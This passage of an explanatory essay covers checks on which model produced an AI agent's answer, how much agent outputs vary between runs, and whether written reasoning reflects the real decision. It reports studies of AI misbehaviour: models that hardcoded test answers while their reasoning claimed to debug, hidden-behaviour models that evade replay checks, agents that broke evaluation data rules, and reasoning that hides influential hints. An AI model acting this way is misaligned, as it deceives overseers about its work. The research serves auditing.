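The test also found that a seemingly expensive "flagship" model's answers were indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. But for 10 of 34 pairs of providers that advertised the same model, the answers differed by more than expected, and the test can't distinguish fraud from a difference in how the providers serve the model.

How well such tests work depends heavily on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier could almost perfectly tell 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 apart from the original, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model.

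A good result describes the service on average during the test, so it can't show which model wrote the forecast on 1 March. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send them to the genuine model, so Bruckner recommends everyday questions with varied wording.

### Zero-knowledge and other cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. With each answer, it then proves that

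y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r the sampling seed. Roughly, the provider commits to the intermediate values of the computation and expresses every step as an equation between them. The verifier tests combinations of these equations at random points that the provider could not predict. If any step is false, the test fails with overwhelming probability.

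In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the commitment and the answer reveal. This protects the provider more than the user. In the scheme that *NanoZK* (2026) describes, an auditor never sees the weights, but the provider still reads the user's prompt in plain text.

The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical. They cited zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for 2,000 tokens at one proof per token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole 4,096-token sequence at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, this takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. Checking the Qwen2.5-32B proof takes 19 seconds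 on one processor core.

The equations work with whole numbers, while models normally use floating-point arithmetic, so Solberg replaces the model with an integer version. The provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top choice matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a maths test. Sable's proof is also not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models.

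Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system that the company released in November. Anthropic says FlashProve is meant to prove that a committed model produced each response. It can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are several times smaller than Sable's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

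Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, explains that FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default proves only one token, the model's top choice after that window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. The purchasing agent's articles and ledger would probably not fit into 1,024 tokens.

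Two other projects relax different requirements. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary servers, with floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) prove much less, but much faster. The provider commits to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a sampled path through the network. A cheating provider can pass any one of these checks but is less likely to pass many. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds.

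All of these proofs refer to whichever weights were committed. With an open-weight model and a system such as Sable, anyone can download the weights and recompute the commitment. With a closed model, the proof shows that the same weights produced every answer, but the customer has to trust the provider about which model they belong to.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a statement containing a hash of what they loaded. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software and model. This takes far less computing time than a cryptographic proof, and the weights stay secret.

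In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the code it runs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, considers this the strongest way to show that the declared code ran, but notes that most commercial model services don't offer it. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's defences. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's H100 chips already support attestation, but Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee. Such attacks may matter here, because the provider usually has physical access to the machine.

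### Replay checks tied to trust levels

Zhou also proposes a cheaper system, published in March 2026, which requires neither special chips nor access to the weights. An agent's certificate states how repeatable its outputs are, and the verifier reruns recorded requests through the provider's ordinary service:

- At the "full" level, the new output must be identical.
- At the "statistical" level, it must be similar enough.
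- At the "none" level, no check is possible, and the agent drops one trust tier. It may then lose access to sensitive credentials.

The main similarity measure is the share of character positions at which two outputs agree. Zhou ran nine models ten times on each of 100 prompts at temperature zero. Average agreement between runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The low scores are partly due to the crude measure, since one extra word near the beginning of an output shifts everything after it.

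Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at only 0.10. Outputs from *different* models agreed at 0.114 of positions on average, so a typical substitute might well pass. Zhou wrongly describes 0.114 as well below the pass mark. The paper also proposes combining four similarity measures, which should work better.

Zhou gives a formula for how much repeated passes can show. If a model passes on n randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most a share ε of similar prompts:

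ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Fifty passes give 8.8%, and 200 give 2.3%. That is enough to rule out wholesale substitution if the pass mark is strict. But the remaining 8.8% could easily include prompts that name one particular supplier, so a model that misbehaved only on those prompts could still pass. In Zhou's experiments, ten prompts were enough to detect about 99% of models with hidden behaviour of this kind, because the extra training had also changed their ordinary answers. A more careful attacker might avoid such side effects.

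### What the customer's agent can ask for

| Check | Who must cooperate | What someone must disclose | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR | The provider, by accepting a seed and revealing how it samples | Weights, prompts and outputs, to the verifier | The text is very close to what the stated model would have written with that seed |
| Activation fingerprints | The provider, by recording activations | Weights, prompts, outputs and fingerprints, to the verifier | Somebody ran the stated model over this text |
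| Statistical tests | Nobody, but the verifier needs a trusted copy or service to compare with | Only ordinary answers | The service resembled the stated model during the test |
| Cryptographic proofs | The provider, usually by serving a special version of the model | A commitment to the weights, and the prompt and output | The committed weights give this output, as far as the proof's rules extend |
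| Trusted hardware | The provider and the chip's maker | A hash of the software and model | The approved software ran, if nobody has broken into the chip |
| Replay checks | The provider, by keeping the same version in service | Prompts and outputs, to whoever reruns them | The outputs were similar enough on the prompts tested |

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models and found that a customer acting alone can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. The customer's main option is statistical tests, which can't provide evidence of which model produced a particular past answer. The customer's agent therefore has to ask the provider for that evidence before the run, preferably in the contract.

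If the purchasing agent uses an open-weight model, Token-DiFR with a seed from the customer is probably the best value. The manufacturer would have to show the verifier the ledger, so the two companies may want an independent auditor to run the check. If the model is closed, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights can use Token-DiFR. The customer would then have to rely on trusted hardware, where the provider offers it, until proofs such as FlashProve's cover longer prompts and random sampling.

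Even the strongest of these checks covers only the step from input to output. The paper on dynamic capabilities shows that if nobody can verify one agent in a chain, the checks on every later agent show only that it correctly processed what it received, which might be false. If a separate news agent had invented the strike at the supplier, the proof that the purchasing agent's model answered 70% would still be valid. It would also be valid if the news was true but the model had reasoned badly, for instance by treating two late deliveries as a trend.

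## When do repeated runs confirm a claim?

Suppose the sceptical colleague reruns the purchasing agent once, with a test account and the saved article and ledger from 1 March, and it again chooses the second supplier. This is weak evidence that the agent reliably makes that choice. An agent that chooses the second supplier 90% of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to produce this match as one that chooses it half the time. A rerun with the original seed on deterministic software is even weaker evidence, because it will match whatever the agent would have done with other seeds.

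It is useful to treat the agent's original decision as one draw from a distribution, which covers all the outcomes the agent could produce in the same execution context and how often it would produce each. Re-execution recovers only that one draw, so estimating the distribution requires fresh runs with new seeds.

### What eight runs out of ten show

Suppose 8 of 10 fresh runs choose the second supplier. The simplest estimate of the underlying rate is 80%, but ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The simplest textbook interval is 80% plus or minus 25 points, which goes above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

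(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share (0.8), n is the number of runs (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 49% to 94%, so ten runs can't quite rule out that the agent does no better than a coin toss.

| Runs that chose the second supplier | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 (the original and one matching rerun) | 34% to 100% |
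| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the manufacturer reports all of them. If it made 30 runs and showed the customer only ten, the intervals are invalid. They also describe only what the agent tends to do, and the second supplier could be the wrong choice however often the agent picks it.

### Comparing forecasts, and checking them against outcomes

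Counting only decisions discards information when the agent also gives a probability. Suppose the ten runs forecast a late delivery with probabilities of 55, 58, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71, 74 and 82%. If the firm's threshold for switching suppliers is 60%, it would switch to the second supplier in eight of the ten runs. The mean is 67% and the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is about 8 points. The original 70% was therefore an ordinary result. A single rerun at 55% would be no reason to think anything had changed, but one at 40% would be, since it is more than three standard deviations below the mean.

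None of this shows that 67% is a good forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose the agent gives each of 50 deliveries a 70% chance of being late in every run, and 20 of them are late. Its forecasts are perfectly stable but 30 points too high. Their average Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

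Real models have shown the same combination of stability and bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers nearly repeatable. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the site's human forecasters, even though the models had probably seen some of the answers in training.

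Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer to a factual question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those sets the majority answer was wrong. A smaller model from the same family was less consistent but about as accurate. Higher agreement was associated with correctness in every condition Ding tested, but only weakly.

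### How much agents vary between runs

A benchmark score usually averages over many tasks, which hides much of the variation on each one. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web applications, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature zero. Of 980 tasks, 113 changed between pass and fail. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) gave each agent three tries at making software run faster. Depending on the agent, 23% to 51% of tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, one agent scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 two runs later.

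Some newer models' average scores vary less from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its full web-development test three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 in the overall grade for Claude Fable 5, against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and results on individual tasks can still change between runs when the average is steady.

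Agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how consistently they solve each problem. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters to a company that can test each answer and keep a good one, but the 15.5% should matter more to a customer who receives one unverified answer.

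In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six pairings of harness and model 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Within a typical pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the pairings reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

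Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Anyone who keeps the best of many runs is therefore especially likely to keep an invalid one, unless they check for rule-breaking first.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

When an agent analyses data, its result also depends on its choice of method. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Working separately, the agents tested six hypotheses about the market, including whether trading volume had changed. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose. The choice between dollars and shares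 explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers about volume.

The agents' choice of measure depended heavily on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation (how far one price change predicts the next), while every agent running Opus 4.6 used a different statistic. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares. The middle half of their volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who had used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree and might not have learned that the answer depends on the measure.

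Letting the agents read each other's work did not settle the question. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute the switching to imitation.

Instructions can also push agents towards a conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets with four models, varying how the prompt described the hypothesis. Calling it plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt openly encouraged a search for supporting results than when it was most sceptical. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs as invalid,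 and excluding them reduced this effect but did not remove it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a stronger effect from beliefs alone. They gave agents a paragraph stating a view for or against immigration, then asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. On average, the two groups reached opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Most of the reports looked sound individually. Across four such questions, 86% passed an AI review. Human experts rated a sample of 40 reports, and for 31 of them, most of the raters found no major error.

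Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested the same immigration question with newer models and found that giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. This may differ from Miao and colleagues' result because Miao's agents had to pick a single result out of 100, which leaves more room for bias. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results, however, raised the share of runs in which Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%. The numerical estimates hardly moved, so a rerun that compared only those would have missed the change in verdicts.

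Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. An m-value of 0.03 means that 97% of plausible analyses would give a less extreme result. They estimate it by having agents sample and log many analyses, so the estimate depends on which methods the agents try. In Gao and Xiao's study, no agent used an approach that 58% of human teams chose for the same hypotheses, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

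The purchasing agent's finding that deliveries have been getting later could similarly depend on how it measured lateness. If a few recent orders were extremely late, the average delay could rise while the share of late orders fell. Repeating the agent's calculation would not reveal this.

### Should an agent always give the same answer?

Deterministic software can remove the variation between runs, but Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) against making it the default. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest of that distribution. An agent that would choose the second supplier in 55% of sampled runs might choose it every time at temperature zero, and so look certain. Deterministic runs can also hide rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, 50 samples have a 64% chance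 of including at least one, while a deterministic test may never produce one.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability:

- bitwise determinism: the output is identical every time;
- distributional reproducibility: the possible outcomes keep the same frequencies;
- semantic stability: the wording may change, but the meaning or the result of the task does not.

One paper argues that model services should put distributional reproducibility and semantic stability ahead of bitwise determinism. Its experiments support this less well than its argument does. In tests of 17 models on reworded versions of standard language questions, accuracy held up better with sampling than without. Claude, for example, kept 85–91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79–82% without. But the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the deterministic result was a single answer,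 so much of the benefit may have come from voting. Most of the models were also old.

The reply to Joshi and colleagues' argument is that an auditor repeating the 1 March run needs determinism to get the same output, while a customer deciding how much to rely on the agent needs sampling to see how often the output would differ. Joshi and colleagues largely accept this, since they call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and for testing whether an update has changed a system's behaviour.

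If the manufacturer controls the serving software, it can make runs repeatable and still measure how much the results vary. It could run the agent on deterministic software with 100 seeds supplied by the customer, report every result, and let an auditor re-execute any of them. The variation in results would then come from the model's own probabilities rather than the number of other users on the server.

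### Why agreement between models is not independent confirmation

Repeated runs of one model reduce the effect of luck, but not the effect of mistakes that all the runs share. If the model misreads the date format in a ledger, a hundred runs may all misread it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) therefore recommends repeating data analyses with models from at least two providers. This helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

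Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each of two models accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, this rises to 3.1%, about six times as high.

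Correlations of that size are realistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the average correlation between the errors of 15 models was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. In a larger test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems.

When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same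 wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models with an average error correlation φ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

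A correlation between models' errors can overstate how much the models have in common. The forecasting errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, but Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. The models' shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common bias. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) similarly found that models asked separately for trading advice shared an optimistic error.

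Using a second model from another family only partly solves the problem of shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing one that differs more from the first.

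Even a model with unrelated errors would base its supplier forecast on the same newspaper article and ledger. Phoning the supplier to ask whether its workers are on strike would test the article's claim.

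## Does the reasoning an agent writes down explain its decision?

Most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This seems like the obvious place to find out why the purchasing agent chose the second supplier. On 1 March, the agent might have written, "The supplier's workers are on strike and its deliveries have been getting later. A late delivery is likely, so I will order elsewhere."

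The model generates its written reasoning in the same way as the forecast, one token at a time. The text may describe what led to the decision, or it may be a plausible story that the model would have written anyway. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the decision. A separate field for the agent's intent, as in Vispute and Kadam's format, does not establish whether the explanation is faithful.

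### What makes an explanation faithful

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes. A prompt P leads to a chain of thought C and then to an answer A. If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the prompt that matters to the answer passes through the reasoning on the way. This gives three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains what the answer needs, so someone who read only the reasoning could predict the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
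- Completeness: the prompt does not reach the answer by a route that bypasses the reasoning. Someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. In symbols, H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose readers who see only the purchasing agent's reasoning correctly guess which supplier it chose 95% of the time. That leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. If also reading the prompt would remove that uncertainty, the prompt contains about 0.29 bits of information about the decision that are not in the reasoning.

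An agent can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If an agent always orders from the second supplier, whatever it reads, its decision is easy to predict and knowing the prompt doesn't improve the prediction. Its reasoning is therefore sufficient and complete, but it isn't necessary, because changing it wouldn't change the decision. Another agent might use its reasoning to work out the risk and rely on the result, which makes the reasoning necessary. But the reasoning would be incomplete if the agent also favoured whichever supplier came first in the prompt and didn't mention it.

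### Faithful reasoning can be wrong

Faithful reasoning differs from good reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning valid when each step is correct and the steps are consistent with each other and with the conclusion.

Suppose the purchasing agent sees two late deliveries, takes them for a trend and raises its forecast for that reason. If it writes this down, its reasoning is faithful but not valid. The reasoning would be valid but unfaithful if the agent wrote a correct argument from the strike and the ledger for choosing the second supplier, but would have chosen that supplier anyway because the name comes first in its list of approved firms.

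The colleague can often check validity by redoing the arithmetic or comparing the reasoning with the tool log. Neither closer reading nor good results will show whether the reasoning is faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 driving scenes to compare two versions of Alpamayo, a model for self-driving cars that writes reasons for its manoeuvres. The version with additional reinforcement learning often planned a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse.

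### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this test and found that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models without the models ever mentioning them.

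*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint probably caused the switch.
4. Have another model read the reasoning and judge whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.
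5. Divide the number of acknowledgements by the number of switches.

If the model switches on 60 questions and acknowledges the hint on 24 of them, it scores 40%. Questions where the hint had no effect don't count. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions because guessing can distort a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that drops the right answer and guesses among the others will pick the hinted one a third of the time.

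This mainly tests whether the written reasoning is complete. The hint in the prompt changes the answer, so if the reasoning doesn't mention it, the hint probably affected the answer through a process the reasoning doesn't show.

### How often models mention the hint

The most often quoted figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen's team planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more reliable.

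Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint.

| Study | Model | Hints acknowledged when they changed the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
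| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

The studies used different hints and judges, so small differences between their faithfulness rates mean little. But rates vary widely within each study, which shows that low faithfulness is not a fixed property of models that reason in text. In Young's tests, a model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did.

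How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. The models Young tested acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints in which someone, such as a professor, suggested the answer. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only harmful hints could therefore overstate how often a model reports what influenced it.

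Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that an answer is much shorter than the thinking behind it and leaves most of it out. If the manufacturer forwards only the agent's answer, the customer will probably miss influences that the full log contains.

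### Training changes what the reasoning reveals

Jia and colleagues show how unfaithful reasoning can develop. They trained a small Google model, Gemma3-1B, on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model increasingly followed the hint, even when the hint was wrong, but rarely mentioned it.

Something similar happened in a task closer to an agent's work. Gemma3-4B received faulty code and a few visible tests, and was rewarded for passing those tests. It often wrote a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the bug. The code then passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never mentioned the table and instead described analyzing the bug.

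Jia and colleagues then changed the training so that the model learned mainly from the reasoning tokens, rather than from direct links between prompt and answer. The model still wrote tables, but it now mentioned them much more often. The benefit also carried over to a situation not seen in training. They trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths problems without hints and tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. The new method did not reduce how often the model followed the hints, but the model kept mentioning them in its reasoning, whereas with ordinary training it mentioned them less and less.

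These were fairly small models. The method needs access to the training process, so the manufacturer can't apply it to a commercial model, though it could ask whether the provider does anything similar.

### Where the measures disagree

Researchers can get different faithfulness rates from the same transcripts. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap was 43.4 points for hints in which someone suggested the answer.

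The methods disagree partly because they look for different things. In one case, the model wrote that a professor had suggested B, analysed the chemistry and wrote that it had "also" arrived at B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement of the hint because the text mentions the professor. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4 did not count it, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. The judge's standard seems more useful here, because the model had switched to B after seeing the hint and its claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading.

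Measures based on the model's computation can also disagree about which model's reasoning is more faithful. Jia and colleagues estimated how necessary a model's reasoning was to its answers by blocking the model's access to that reasoning and measuring how much the answer probabilities changed. A model that depends more on its reasoning should show a larger change. The change was smaller for Qwen3-8B than for the DeepSeek model, even though Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of hints and the DeepSeek model acknowledged 54.3%. Another measure, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order.

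Zaman and Srivastava (2025), as summarised by Nwadike and colleagues, make the more basic objection that hint tests assume a faithful explanation must mention every cause. A hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning. For example, the professor's note might lead the model to look for arguments in favour of B, and those arguments might then decide the answer. The reasoning would then have produced the answer, even though it left out why the model looked for those arguments.

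The objection is a fair point about causes, but the explanation can still mislead someone who relies on it. A reader who doesn't know about the note would expect the model to choose B again when the note is gone, and would often be wrong.

### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues used them on Claude models in 2023, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The procedure is roughly:

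1. Save the question, the reasoning and the answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off partway, insert a mistake into one of the steps, or paraphrase the text.
3. Have the model answer again, starting from the altered reasoning.
4. Compare the old and new answers over many questions.

If cutting or corrupting the written reasoning rarely changes the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on it. Paraphrasing the reasoning is a useful control because it keeps the meaning and so should not change the answer. According to Young's summary, Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied substantially from task to task. A result from testing an agent on maths problems therefore may not apply to its purchasing decisions.

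An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Suppose the colleague edits the purchasing agent's reasoning to say "the strike has ended", and the forecast stays at 70%. The agent may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have reread the article and noticed the mistake.

Jia and colleagues deal with this by changing the same fact in one place at a time. They alter a hint's value first in the prompt and then in the reasoning, and measure how far each change moves the probabilities of the answers. If D_C is the effect of the change in the reasoning and D_P the effect of the change in the prompt, the score is

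(D_C − D_P) / (D_C + D_P)

A score of +1 means that only the reasoning matters, and −1 means that only the prompt does. If changing the reasoning has three times the effect of changing the prompt, the score is 0.5. In the arithmetic task, the score fell further below zero during ordinary training, which is good evidence that the written steps were losing influence on the answer.

### Removing the news story

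The direct way to test whether a stated reason mattered to a decision is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether the decision changes. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a car changes lane and the stated reason is a fallen tree. If that reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. They create such test scenes with image-editing software. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a variant in which researchers ask the model for an edit to the input that would reverse its decision, then make the edit and check whether the decision reverses.

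A single explanation can't provide this evidence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, point out that each of a model's answers may look coherent alone, and inconsistency appears only when someone compares its answers to related inputs. Similarly, Foutter and colleagues note that a driving model's explanation can match what the car does at every step and still be a justification the model added to a decision it reached in another way.

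For the purchasing agent, the colleague would remove the newspaper's strike story and rerun the agent with everything else from 1 March unchanged. The colleague would use a test account and give the agent saved search results so that it can't find the story again.

One rerun is not enough to show whether the story affected the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests that treat single outputs as definitive. The earlier ten runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, so one run with the story and one without it would differ by about 9 points on average even if the story had no effect. Hint tests have the same problem. Some answers that change after a hint would have changed anyway, and in those cases a model that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left out anything that affected its answer.

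The colleague should therefore compare ten runs with ten runs, which reduces the standard error of the difference to about 3.6 points. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Material the agent receives | Average forecast of late delivery | Runs that choose the second supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything from 1 March | 67% | 8 of 10 |
| Without the newspaper story | 66% | 8 of 10 |
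| Without the trade bulletin | 66% | 8 of 10 |
| Without either report of the strike | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| Without the ledger's late deliveries | 65% | 7 of 10 |

The agent's explanation was right about the strike, which mattered a great deal. Both the newspaper story and the trade bulletin reported it, and either source was enough, so if the colleague had removed only the newspaper story, the strike would have looked irrelevant. The agent's other stated reason, that deliveries had been getting later, made no difference that ten runs could detect, so the explanation was probably misleading about the ledger.

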